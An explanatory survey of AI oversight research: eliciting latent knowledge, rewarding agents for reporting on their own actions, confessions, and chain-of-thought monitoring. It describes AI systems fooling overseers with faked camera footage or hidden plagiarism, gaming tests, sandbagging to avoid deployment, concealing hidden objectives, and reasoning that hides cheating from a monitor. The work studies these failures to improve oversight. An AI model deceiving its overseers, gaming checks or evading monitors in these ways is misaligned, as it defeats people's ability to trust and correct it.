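A universal overseer doesn't have to understand everything about how the agent works. When Dai asked about this, Christiano answered that the overseer must know which facts the model knows, and gave linear regression as an example. Linear regression fits a straight-line formula to data, for example to predict a backup's size from its number of files. Fitting the formula by computer is much easier than designing it by hand, but Christiano thought the result probably doesn't know anything its user doesn't.

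Other computations are harder to match. For example, a program might predict what will happen in a room with two people, Alice and Bob, by simulating every atom in it. A reasonable observer might say that the program has extensive beliefs about Alice and Bob, although it stores only the positions and movements of atoms. The overseer would have to find a rule that connects the atoms to the people. Christiano hoped that finding this rule wouldn't be much harder than finding the physics. He was more worried about opaque methods that work but have no supporting argument that a person could follow.

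Christiano hoped that the overseer could learn to trust such methods from their record. If a process has been right whenever somebody could check, the simplest explanation may be that it is right in general. Dai objected that the record fits equally well with the process being right only in the cases that somebody can check. He thought this second explanation might still have a probability of almost one half, which would be dangerous in a scheme that relies on many such judgments. Christiano asked where that figure came from, and neither of them had a way to calculate the odds. Christiano also thought the second explanation would be catastrophic only if the process was actively exploiting the unchecked cases.

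### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) turned this disagreement into a concrete research problem. Latent knowledge is information that a model uses internally but does not state. The Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, *ARC's first technical report*, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

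In one example, an AI operates a vault that protects a diamond from theft. One part of the AI, the *predictor*, forecasts what the camera will show next, given the current footage and a possible sequence of actions. People can't follow most of the action sequences, which involve complicated machinery, but they can watch the predicted video and say whether it looks good. The AI then searches for actions whose predicted videos people would rate highly.

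Some of these actions protect the diamond. Others replace it with a fake or put a screen in front of the camera, and the video looks just as good. Christiano and colleagues did not object to installing more cameras, but a sufficiently sophisticated plan might defeat all of them, and the owners would still have an AI that was searching for ways to fool them.

The predictor seems to know when a screen is hiding a theft from the camera, because it can't forecast that the camera will go on showing a diamond unless something in its computation reflects the screen. Christiano and colleagues restricted themselves to clear cases of knowledge rather than trying to define knowledge in general. In these cases, the question concerns a concrete fact, the model understands the words, and its accurate predictions depend on that fact. This makes the task narrower than achieving ascription universality. The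 model has to avoid answers that it clearly knows to be worse than another, and the training method mustn't use much more computation than training without the safeguard.

### Two reporters with the same training record

The obvious approach is to add a *reporter*, a component that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can train it on cases where they are sure what happened and hope it also answers truthfully in cases where they are unsure.

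To see how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues assumed that both the predictor and the human reason with a *Bayesian network*, a set of variables linked by arrows that show which depend on which. The human's network might have a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "out of the country". The predictor's might have a separate variable for what is at each point in space.

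One possible reporter, the *direct translator*, looks up where the diamond is in the predictor's variables and converts the result into the human's terms. Another, the *human simulator*, takes only the video and the actions, works out what a person would believe after seeing them, and gives that as its answer. Three simple cases show the difference:

| What happens | What a person believes | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
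|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | The diamond is there | Yes | Yes |
| Theft in full view | The diamond is gone | No | No |
| Theft behind a faked video | The diamond is there | Yes if there were no theft; here, no | Yes |

The training data contains only cases like the first two, because those are the ones people can label reliably. Both reporters answer them perfectly, so their training scores are the same and give no reason to prefer either. Adding cases like the third doesn't help if the labels come from people who have watched the video. They would label the diamond as present, and training would penalise the translator for being right. Any other labelling mistake that the simulator can reproduce also favours it.

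If training produces the simulator, the owners still have their original problem. The AI will again search for plans that make the reporter output "the diamond is safe," and fooling a person achieves that.

None of this shows that training would produce the simulator. Christiano and colleagues found it plausible that a reporter trained on easy questions would translate, since the predictor has already inferred what is going on. But they wanted a method that would work however capable the model became and whatever it learned, because they feared that a method that worked for human-level AI might break down soon afterwards, leaving too little time to develop another. So they treated their research as a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a possible situation where it fails. One plausible failure is enough to reject the method. Their counterexamples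 are therefore little evidence of how often a method would fail in practice.

### Letting somebody who knows label the data

The labels would be better coming from somebody who knew more than the video showed, so the builder proposes that a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the footage. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could find by looking. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer checks for flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong and concludes that the video is genuine. A reporter that copies the observer now gives a wrong answer in training, while the translator gives the right one.

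The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a much more thorough observer, who checks for as many flaws as the model has the capacity to consider. This reporter catches flaw 9, because the operator's plan used only ideas that a person can understand. It does as well as the translator on all the training data. But the vault's AI might later corrupt the camera's memory by exploiting a property of transistors that no human knows about, and this reporter would then report that nothing was wrong.

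People could label more cases correctly if they learned more about transistors, perhaps with AI assistants that do experiments and explain the results. However, *gradient descent*, which trains a network through many small adjustments to its parameters, may acquire some knowledge with far less computation than it takes to produce an explanation that people can follow. For example, predicting how a protein folds might take much less computation than explaining why it folds that way. The predictor would then outperform the people and their assistants whenever both had comparable computation, and a simulation of the best-informed human would still pass every test.

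### Making the simulator more expensive

If the labels can't separate the two reporters, a penalty on how they work might. Training would then minimise

$$\text{error in the answers} + \lambda \times \text{computation used by the reporter}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Since both reporters make the same errors, training should favour the one that uses less computation. That ought to be the translator, which can look up an answer in work that the predictor has already done, whereas the simulator has to reason through a person's whole picture of the world to answer a single question.

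But the amount of computation the simulator needs depends mainly on the human's network, while the amount the translator needs can grow with the predictor's network. Suppose the simulator needs a billion steps (an invented figure) and the predictor has $10^{13}$ variables. If the translator has to read one in a thousand of them, it needs ten billion steps, and the penalty favors the simulator. Christiano and colleagues considered this counterexample less conclusive than the others. The counterexample works only if the reasoning that the simulator must do in training isn't too hard, and they couldn't rule out that a cleverly chosen dataset would give the translator a lasting advantage.

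"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalizing a reporter for how late in the predictor's computation it reads. The predictor has to infer that somebody took the diamond before it can generate the final images, so the translator can stop reading early, whereas the simulator seems to need the complete video.

In the counterexample, a robber first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, then steals the diamond only if he can do so unnoticed. After the tampering, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is not yet certain whether he will take it. A bad reporter can answer "yes" as soon as it finds that either the diamond will be safe or people will believe that it is, so it stops earlier than the translator and gets a smaller penalty.

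Several of these ideas seemed to handle the simplest form of the problem, and Christiano and colleagues were no longer sure that it had a single fundamental obstacle. Christiano put the chance that the problem was solvable in the worst case at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

### Correcting for what people believe

Theorists who study how AI systems learn from human ratings have since looked at the problem from the other side, by modelling the evaluator's beliefs. Suppose a person who sees a clean video thinks there is a 95% chance that the diamond is safe, and rates the video 95 out of 100. She rates an empty pedestal 0, because then she is sure that the diamond is gone. If the designer knows these probabilities, he can solve for the value $u$ that she places on a safe diamond:

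$$0.95 \times u + 0.05 \times 0 = 95, \qquad u = 100$$

When a faked video hides a theft, he can now score the theft 0, the value she places on a missing diamond, instead of the 95 she gave the video. He can learn what she wants from her ratings even though the video can fool her.

The calculation depends on knowing her beliefs accurately. If the designer thought she was only 80% sure, he would get a value of about 119 for the same diamond. And if it never occurs to her that somebody might swap the diamond for a fake, her ratings contain no information about how bad she would find that. Even with a perfect model of her beliefs, he would still need something like the direct translator to find out which videos are fake.

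## Training the agent to report on its own actions

The vault's owners had no guaranteed way to make a separate reporter translate the predictor's internal information. A more direct idea is to have the agent describe its own action and reward it for a useful description. Christiano proposed this in 2016, and OpenAI tested a similar method on one of its leading models in 2025.

### An action and a report

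In Christiano's scheme, the agent receives an input $x$ and returns an action $y$ together with a report $z$, which the overseer reads before scoring the action. In Taylor and colleagues' example, the action is a story and the report lists the works the story refers to or copies from. They wanted the report to be as informative as possible even when this lowers the action's score, as it would for a plagiarised story.

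The most obvious way to train for both is to add the two scores:

$$r(y,z) = B(x,y,z) + \lambda \cdot \text{Info}(x,y,z)$$

Here Info measures how much the overseer learns about the action from the report, and $\lambda$ is its weight in the sum. A hypothetical example shows why the sum fails. An agent has to write an essay and can either write an original one or lightly rewrite published work. The overseer slightly prefers the rewritten work if it doesn't know the source.

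| Essay and report | $B$ | Info | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, nothing to disclose | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Copied, sources hidden | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Copied, sources disclosed | 0.1 | 1 | $0.1 + \lambda$ |

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the disclosed copy earns 0.6, so the agent does best by copying and hiding its sources. With $\lambda = 1$, the disclosed copy earns 1.1, so the agent copies to have something to disclose. The agent switches from hiding its sources to disclosing them at $\lambda = 0.8$. No value of $\lambda$ makes the original essay the best choice, because it always earns 0.1 less than the concealed copy.

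Rewarding the agent for saying it has nothing to disclose wouldn't help unless the overseer could tell whether that was true, because the agent could say the same about a copied essay.

### Separate rewards for the two outputs

Christiano considered rewarding the action only for its quality and the report only for its informativeness. This is easy to write down for *policy gradient* methods, a common kind of reinforcement learning. Let $\theta$ be the network's parameters and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ the probability that the network produces $y$ when given $x$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction in which to move the parameters to make $y$ more likely. Ordinary training multiplies the gradients for both outputs by the same total reward:

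$$\Delta\theta \propto (B + \lambda\,\text{Info})\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x,y)\right]$$

The repair gives each output its own multiplier:

$$\Delta\theta \propto B\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) + \text{Info}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x,y)$$

Training now makes the agent more likely to report which sources it copied, even though doing so sharply lowers the essay's score. Once the agent reliably reports its copying, a copied essay scores 0.1 and an original one scores 0.8, so training favours original essays.

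Christiano doubted that this would work, and the scheme does have weaknesses. The essay's score still depends on the report, so training favours essays whose faults the report fails to mention. If the network copies a book in a way that it can't describe afterwards, the essay keeps its score of 0.9. Because both outputs come from the same parameters, a network that has learned to pursue high essay scores in general might also shape its reports to raise them, even though it was never trained to do so. The result of training is also harder to predict because the agent as a whole no longer maximises a single quantity.

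### Paying for a disclosure only once

In May 2017, AI safety researcher William Saunders tried to remove the conflict by changing when the overseer reads the agent's explanation. In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, he proposed that the overseer score each action before seeing its explanation, using only what it had learned from earlier explanations. The explanation then earns a reward only for information that is new to the overseer.

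In the essay case, the first time the agent copies an essay and discloses its sources, it earns $0.9 + \lambda$, which is more than either alternative earns for any positive $\lambda$. The second time, the overseer recognises the trick and the explanation contains nothing new, so the same behaviour earns 0.1. From then on, an original essay earns more. The agent has no reason to save a trick for later, because each action is a separate episode and later rewards don't count.

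This depends on explanations that apply beyond a single case. If the library has 10,000 books and each disclosure teaches the overseer one title, the agent can profit from copying 10,000 times. But if one disclosure reveals how the agent rewrites what it copies, the overseer may be able to catch every later copy. Saunders also pointed out that explaining is hard to learn because the agent earns each reward only once, and that the agent may be able to carry out a deception well before it can explain it. The deception would go undetected during that time.

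### Rare checks with large penalties

Saunders also proposed a method that doesn't need the agent's cooperation. In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, he suggested that the overseer check for forbidden actions at random and make the penalty inversely proportional to the chance of catching one. He took the principle from Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1789 that a punishment must be larger the less certain it is.

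Suppose the overseer compares each essay with 10 books drawn at random from the 10,000. It catches a copy from one book with probability 0.001. If the penalty is 1,000, a copied essay has an expected reward of

$$0.9 - 0.001 \times 1000 = -0.1$$

The original, at 0.8, is now clearly better. In the puzzle with the scrambling function, the overseer would have to guess the agent's random string, so the penalty would have to exceed $10^{48}$. An agent that learns by trial and error would never experience such a penalty. Saunders therefore had to assume that the agent correctly understands the reward scheme without having seen it operate.

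The scheme also penalizes the agent for honest uncertainty. An agent that writes about Shakespeare risks resembling some book it has never read. If it puts this risk at 30%, its expected penalty is 0.3, and the value of an essay worth 0.8 falls to 0.5. It would then prefer to write about an obscure blog post, an essay worth 0.6 with almost no risk. Worse, the agent gains by choosing actions whose faults, if any, are hard to detect. Estimating the probability of detection for each action would reduce these distortions, but this is difficult.

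Saunders also designed a small experiment in *Proposal for an Implementable Toy Model of Informed Oversight*. An agent removes a sensitive variable from a dataset so that an overseer can't predict it, but gets a second reward for keeping the variable in a form that its own network can read. The agent's explanation is a copy of that network with random noise added, and the agent chooses how much noise. The amount of noise would measure how honest the agent is. Saunders predicted, but did not show, that the agent would look for encodings that it could decode and the overseer couldn't.

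### What form a report should take

All of these schemes need a format for the report. A list of sources can expose plagiarism but not a message hidden in a picture's pixels, and a format designed for both could still miss an offence nobody has thought of. Taylor and colleagues did not settle what kind of report would be open-ended enough to cover all three.

Saunders considered two general forms of evidence. One is a set of locations in a record of the agent's memory, which would work if every forbidden action leaves a trace there. The other is any text up to some maximum length. Most such texts are gibberish that the overseer can ignore, but some might persuade it that a safe action is forbidden.

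Language models have made free text the usual format for these reports. A free-text report can in principle mention any offence, so its usefulness now depends heavily on whether the model describes the flaws it can detect.

### Flaws that a model detects but does not describe

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI made an early attempt to measure this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They trained language models to summarise one aspect of a text, judge whether a summary had flaws, and describe a flaw in words. One flawed summary, for example, placed a story in a medieval kingdom but omitted that the kingdom was in the video game Minecraft. A single network learned all the tasks together, so if it could recognise a flaw when summarising, it should also have been able to recognise it when criticising.

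The model's critiques helped people find flaws that writers had deliberately hidden in summaries. People who saw the critiques found the intended flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for people without them. They also didn't seem to accept many more bad critiques, since the writers considered 71% of the critiques these people submitted valid, compared with 73% for people working alone.

To compare judging with criticising, Saunders and colleagues generated pairs of answers to the same question. They kept one from each pair, chosen either by the model's own judgment or by how severe a flaw its critiques revealed. If the model described every flaw it detected, the two methods should have worked about equally well. For summaries, choosing by judgment gave better results, and the gap was about the same for small and large models. Judgment also worked better on logic puzzles, while critiques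 worked better on addition and reading comprehension.

Part of the gap may not reflect knowledge worth reporting. For example, a model might recognise the writing style of a person whose summaries often have flaws, and mark a summary down without having found a flaw in it. The models were trained to imitate human examples and were not rewarded for getting flawed answers past a judge, so the gap shows that a model can leave flaws unmentioned without any incentive to hide them. These models are far less capable than current ones, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about today's systems.

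### An opponent with a reason to object

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018. It removes the incentive to stay silent by having an opponent criticize the agent's work. Each debater earns a reward when the human judge sides with it. If one debater defends a copied essay, the other wins by naming the book it was copied from. In the essay case, disclosing the copying lowers the author's reward by 0.8 but doesn't lower the opponent's.

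However, the opponent has to name the right book. A copy of the author's network can draw on the same literature, but it may not be able to identify which work the author used this time unless it can also read the author's activations. The opponent also gains by inventing flaws. Saunders and colleagues warned that a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a good critique of a poor one, and they described early debate experiments with human debaters as having generally mixed results.

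### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (December 2025) describes a method that comes close to Christiano's separated rewards. After finishing its answer, the model writes a second output, the *confession*. In it, the model lists the explicit and implicit instructions that the answer should have followed, analyses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgment calls. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone. That score never affects the reward for the answer, so a model that admits to cheating keeps any reward it earned by cheating.

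OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks that were designed to provoke misbehaviour and differed from those used in training. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess 4.4% of the time. If this is a share of all responses, as the wording suggests, the share of misbehaviour that went unreported is larger. For example, if the model had misbehaved in 20% of its responses, it would have failed to confess in 22% of those cases. OpenAI attributed most of the failures to confess to confusion, such as an ambiguous instruction or a mistake that the model hadn't noticed.

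*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model might confess truthfully even if the confession judge doesn't know whether the answer was honest. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the tests, so it earns more reward by cheating. If a false confession also fools the judge half the time, the model still does better by confessing truthfully, as long as the judge accepts a truthful confession more than half the time. That seems likely when the model can point to the trick it used.

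An experiment with a deliberately weak judge supports this. The model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences regardless of their true length, so the judge missed more and more failures. The same judge scored the confessions, but the model still learned to admit nearly all of its failures.

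The argument is weaker when misconduct leaves no visible trace. A judge who sees a well-disguised copied essay may accept "I used no sources" 95% of the time. For the argument to hold, the judge must accept a truthful confession even more often. The experiment doesn't test this case, because anyone can detect the word-count trick by counting the words.

### How confessions differ from the 2016 idea

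Christiano wanted the overseer to use the report when scoring the action, but under OpenAI's method the confession doesn't change the answer's score. In the essay case, the copied essay still scores 0.9 after the agent confesses, and the original scores 0.8. Training continues to favour copying, but the agent now has a reason to disclose it. OpenAI therefore presents confessions as a tool for monitoring and diagnosing misbehaviour rather than preventing it.

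Developers could use what they learn from confessions to fix the reward by hand, for instance by adding a plagiarism check. If they instead lowered the answer's reward automatically after each confession, they would return to Christiano's separated scheme, and training would favour answers whose faults the model fails to confess.

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after an improved round of training. After training, a model that had misbehaved was more likely to name the misbehaviour as a failure to meet an objective, where before it had often only expressed uncertainty. Training changed little when the model had behaved well. Confessions seemed to get worse on one test, in which the model was told that a score above 50% would prevent its deployment and sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose. Most of the apparent failures were borderline cases in which the model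 admitted giving wrong answers but not that it was trying to stay below the limit. An overseer would probably consider that motive the most important part of the report.

Barak and colleagues acknowledge that, because a confession follows a fixed format, a model might answer honestly about everything on the list and still not mention a problem that nobody thought to ask about. Taylor and colleagues had left this question open.

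### Models trained to conceal

OpenAI's tests encouraged misbehaviour in the answer, but they didn't specifically reward lying in the confession. A harder test uses a model trained to lie about itself. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li (2026) fine-tuned models with hidden objectives to admit factual mistakes on simple questions. This honesty extended to their hidden objectives. Interrogation detected these objectives with an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms, compared with 0 for models without this training. It recovered between 28% and 100% of their details.

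Training an agent to report honestly on its own actions may not require a special reporting format. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on a range of models that lie. The best methods fine-tuned the model on general examples of not deceiving people and used prompts that encourage honesty.

Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, separate the report from the action more thoroughly by giving each its own parameters. They train a small add-on to the network, called a LoRA adapter, and leave it off while the model answers. Then they turn it on and prompt for a review that ends in "pass" or "fail". They never give the review to the main model, and training the adapter can't change the main model's answers.

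They tested this on a version of the language model Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented biases and never admit it. One bias favours answers that mention a country's population even when it is irrelevant. Because the biases are fictional, an outside reviewer has no reason to find such a detail suspicious.

| Reviewer | Biased responses caught | Clean responses passed |
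|---|---|---|
| The trained model, without the adapter | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The trained model, with the best adapter | 96.6% | 95.3% |

The ordinary model could use only the visible text, so the adapter's gain over it suggests that the adapter accessed knowledge inside the trained model. Dietz and colleagues ran each configuration once and reported the best of two to four prompts, which probably inflates the result somewhat. Their best adapter reprocessed the whole conversation. When they instead left the activations from the original answer unchanged, the average of the two rates fell from 96% to between 85% and 87%.

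Because the adapter has separate parameters, training it to report doesn't change the agent's actions, which addresses part of the worry about Christiano's scheme. But if developers then trained the main model to pass the adapter's reviews, the main model could learn misbehaviour that the adapter misses.

### False confessions

A model can also confess to things it never did. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked an ordinary Llama 3.3 70B model about various traits. The model claimed four traits that nobody had trained into it, such as inventing citations and promoting itself, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. With 40 questions per trait, these figures are rough, but the difference between the model families is large.

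Detail doesn't make a confession reliable either. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) looked for confessions of 14 hidden traits using three prompts, and the rates varied greatly with both trait and prompt. One control model had learned from a harmless teacher and had no hidden trait, yet it gave a specific, sinister account of wanting to maximise engagement and collect data. The wording of the question largely determined the details. An overseer who rewards Info for how revealing a report sounds would reward this account too, so each confession needs to be checked against independent evidence. The overseer can check a confession of copying an essay by opening the book the model names, but checking a confessed goal would require evidence from the model's behaviour, reasoning or activations.

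## Reading the agent's written reasoning

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before it acts, which helps it work out what to do. An overseer who reads this text may learn why the agent did something without having to ask it for a confession afterwards.

### How a chain-of-thought monitor works

The reader is usually another language model, since agents write far more reasoning than people could check. Suppose the agent on the shared server lists two image folders and sees that the file names match but the dates don't. It deletes one folder anyway and calls it a duplicate in its summary. A monitor would handle the case roughly as follows:

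1. The administrator chooses a property to look for, such as calling a folder a duplicate without believing it.
2. The monitor receives the agent's instructions, its chain of thought and a description of the property.
3. The monitor predicts whether the agent's behaviour has the property.

A second monitor answers the same question but receives the agent's commands and outputs instead of its reasoning. The commands and outputs show a deletion and a wrong statement, but not whether the statement was a lie or an honest mistake. The first monitor can distinguish the two if the chain of thought contains the sentence "The dates differ, so these probably aren't the same images".

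Researchers measure how much the reasoning helps by comparing the scores of a monitor that reads it and a monitor that doesn't, on cases where they know the right answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines *monitorability* as the ability of a monitor to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. Monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the agent, because a more capable monitor can infer more from the same text.

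### What the agent must write and the monitor must understand

A monitor of this kind can succeed only if the agent writes down the relevant reasoning and the monitor understands it. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, express the first condition with *mutual information*, which measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let $X$ be the prompt, $Z$ the chain of thought, $O$ the agent's output and $Y$ the property that the monitor has to predict, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. Let $\delta$ be the accuracy that the best possible monitor gains by reading the chain of thought as well as the prompt. Then

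$$0 \le \delta \le \sqrt{2\,I(Y;Z \mid X)}$$

where $I(Y;Z \mid X)$ is the mutual information between the property and the chain of thought for a reader who already knows the prompt. If it is zero, reading the reasoning gains nothing. If it is 0.005 (measured with natural logarithms), reading the reasoning can add at most 10 percentage points of accuracy.

A chain of thought can be informative about the output and still be useless to the monitor. Because the property depends only on the prompt and the output, the information splits into two parts:

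$$I(O;Z \mid X) = I(O;Z \mid Y,X) + I(Y;Z \mid X)$$

An agent's written reasoning can help a reader predict its output without revealing whether that output has the property being monitored. If the reasoning is all about variable names, a reader can predict much of a program's text but not whether the program cheats. So a chain of thought may be useless to a monitor even when the agent can't solve the task without it.

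The second condition concerns the monitor's limitations. Anwar and colleagues divide its errors into two sources. The *information gap* arises when the monitor can't infer the agent's actions from its reasoning, for instance because the agent reasons in a private code. *Elicitation error* arises when the monitor could infer the actions but misjudges whether they have the property, perhaps because nobody has defined cheating precisely. They expect elicitation error to be the larger problem for current models, which have little ability to reason in a private code. Using the agent itself as the monitor would eliminate the information gap, but the agent could still misjudge what counts as cheating.

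A monitor can follow an agent's reasoning even if the agent doesn't write down every step. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that skips the step $2 \times 2 = 4$ in a long multiplication. A monitor that also knows this fact can follow the rest. They therefore distinguish monitorability from *faithfulness*, which is how accurately the written reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer. They consider full faithfulness an unnecessarily strict standard that may be impossible to measure.

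### OpenAI's tests

In December 2025 OpenAI introduced a suite of 13 monitorability tests, which together cover 24 environments. They are of three types.

An *intervention* test changes the agent's prompt and checks whether its behaviour changes too. Researchers might add a hint that the answer is C. The monitor then has to find evidence in the chain of thought that the hint influenced the answer.

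A *process* test uses a task with only a few valid solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires certain theorems. Human experts list the solutions in advance, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.

In an *outcome-property* test, the monitor uses the agent's reasoning to predict something that researchers can check in the output, such as whether a program exploits a flaw in its tests.

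The score for an outcome-property test combines two rates. *Sensitivity* is the share of cheating runs that the monitor flags, and *specificity* is the share of honest runs that it correctly leaves alone. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) gives the formula as a simple product:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{specificity}$$

Suppose a model cheats in 40 of 100 runs, and a monitor flags 32 of those runs and 6 of the 60 honest ones. Its sensitivity is 0.8 and its specificity is 0.9, so its score, the product of the two, is 0.72. A monitor that never flags anything is right in 60 of the 100 runs, but its sensitivity is 0, so its score is also 0.

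Intervention tests need an adjustment, because the model might have given the hinted answer anyway. Suppose it answers C in 20% of runs without the hint and in 80% of runs with it. The hint then accounts for at least 60 of every 80 C answers, or 75%:

$$\frac{0.8 - 0.2}{0.8} = 0.75$$

Nobody can tell which of the 80 answers these are, so the test only requires the monitor to attribute 75% of the 80 to the hint. If the monitor attributes 60% to the hint, its sensitivity is $0.6 / 0.75 = 0.8$. At 75% or above, its sensitivity is 1.

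### What makes a model easier to monitor

In almost every setting OpenAI studied, reading the chain of thought worked substantially better than reading only actions and outputs. Most leading reasoning models were fairly monitorable, but scores were very low on a test called Scruples, which checks whether a model's reasoning reveals that it is trying to please the user.

Models that reasoned for longer tended to be easier to monitor, presumably because longer text can include more of the relevant information. Reinforcement learning could have made models harder to monitor, for instance by rewarding shorter reasoning or by steering them away from reasoning that leads to low rewards. OpenAI followed two of its largest training runs and found that monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little. It noted that two runs can't rule out a decline at larger scales.

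Larger models can be harder to monitor because they do more computation for each word they write, so more of their reasoning can stay in their activations. OpenAI trained a series of models whose *pretraining* (the initial training on large amounts of text) varied a hundredfold in computation. A small model that reasoned at length could roughly match the capability of a large one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor.

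Choosing the small model requires more computation when the model runs and may slightly reduce capability. OpenAI calls this tradeoff a *monitorability tax*. The size of the tax is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend.

More capable monitors did better, as did monitors that reasoned for longer. Longer reasoning helped more when the monitor could read the agent's chain of thought. It also helped to ask the agent for something like a confession, with a follow-up question such as whether it had meaningfully used the hint. The monitor gained less from this when it saw only the agent's reply and not the new chain of thought, where agents wrote things they left out of their replies.

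### Where the tests go wrong

The intervention score is sensitive to chance. Guan and colleagues estimate a hint's effect from 30 runs with it and 30 without. If a hint has no effect, random variation will still make it look effective about half the time, which lowers the monitor's score for missing an influence that doesn't exist.

This led to a false alarm in OpenAI's original results. On a test of *sandbagging* (doing badly on purpose), monitorability seemed to fall late in a large reinforcement learning run. In most of the later cases the model wasn't sandbagging, so its reasoning contained no sandbagging to detect. In April 2026, Guan and colleagues introduced a stricter procedure that uses 60% of the runs to select problems where the hint clearly works and the other 40% to calculate the score. From about step 600, fewer than 10% of the problems qualified, which is too few to report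 a result.

However, filtering makes models harder to compare, because a hint that affects one model may not affect another, so their scores can come from different sets of questions. The test also becomes too easy when a hint's real effect is small. If a hint raises the share of C answers from 50% to 51%, the monitor gets a perfect sensitivity score by flagging one in 51 C answers.

*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) identifies a more basic problem. Whether a hint caused an answer depends on what the model would have done without it, but the score uses only what the researchers observed. In the earlier example, a monitor that flags 75% of the C answers gets a perfect sensitivity score even if the hint didn't cause some of those answers. The usual definition of a caused answer also leaves out cases where the hint changed the model's reasoning but not its answer.

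Outcome-property tests avoid this problem but need a reliable rule for labelling the output. OpenAI's suite includes coding tasks that are supposed to be impossible without cheating, in some cases because the program must be a fraction of the length of a reference solution. A capable model can sometimes write a valid program that short. The test then labels an honest solution as cheating and lowers the monitor's score for not flagging it.

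The three types of test also differ in how much they reveal about safety. A model that names the theorems it used may still hide that it stole data, so a good score on a process test is only indirect evidence that a monitor would catch misbehaviour. As models misbehave less often in tests, researchers will have to rely more on such neutral tasks, and OpenAI says it is an open question how well these predict real failures.

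### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, measured how often models mention something that swayed them. He gave 12 open-weight reasoning models (whose parameters anyone can download) 498 multiple-choice questions with misleading hints. Some hints cited a professor's opinion, for example, and others cited an answer key obtained without permission. In 10,506 cases, the model chose the wrong answer that the hint suggested. Young then searched the chain of thought and the visible answer separately for words related to the hint.

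| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer omits the hint |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning mentions the hint** | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| **Reasoning omits the hint** | 0.5% | 11.8% |

In 55.4% of all influenced cases, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the answer did not, so a monitor that read only the answers would miss them. These make up about 63% of the cases in which the reasoning mentioned the hint. In another 11.8% of influenced cases, neither the reasoning nor the answer mentioned it.

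One model correctly reasoned that an object is more likely to enter the right main bronchus because that bronchus is wider and more vertical. It then noted that the supposed answer key gave a different answer, decided to follow the key, and replied with only "C". Such unexplained answers were the most common pattern among the models that omitted the most, so they account for much of the gap. Other omissions are more misleading. In a question about diabetes, DeepSeek-R1 followed the hint and then justified its answer with a medical mechanism that appeared nowhere in its reasoning.

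The models varied widely. The share of cases in which only the reasoning mentioned the hint was 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B and 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash.

Young's keyword search is a crude method. It counted words such as "source" and "evaluation" as acknowledgements, but these can easily appear for other reasons in a chain of thought thousands of words long. It would also miss paraphrases, and even a genuine mention doesn't show that the model said the hint had decided its answer. The 11.8% could therefore be too high or too low, but the difference between reasoning and answers is probably too large for the method alone to explain.

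### Training against a monitor

If a monitor can detect cheating from an agent's reasoning, a developer may want to lower the agent's reward whenever the monitor flags cheating. In a made-up example, the agent earns 1 if its program passes the tests and loses 1 if the monitor finds signs of cheating. The task is hard, so an honest attempt passes only 30% of the time.

| What the agent does | Average reward |
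|---|---|
| Solves the task honestly | 0.3 |
| Cheats and says so in its reasoning | 0 |
| Cheats but its reasoning looks honest | 1 |

Training favours honest work over open cheating, as the developer intended. But if the agent happens to cheat without showing it in its reasoning, training favours this hidden cheating even more strongly. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI warned in 2025 that such pressure can lead to *obfuscation*, where the model keeps misbehaving but its chain of thought no longer shows it.

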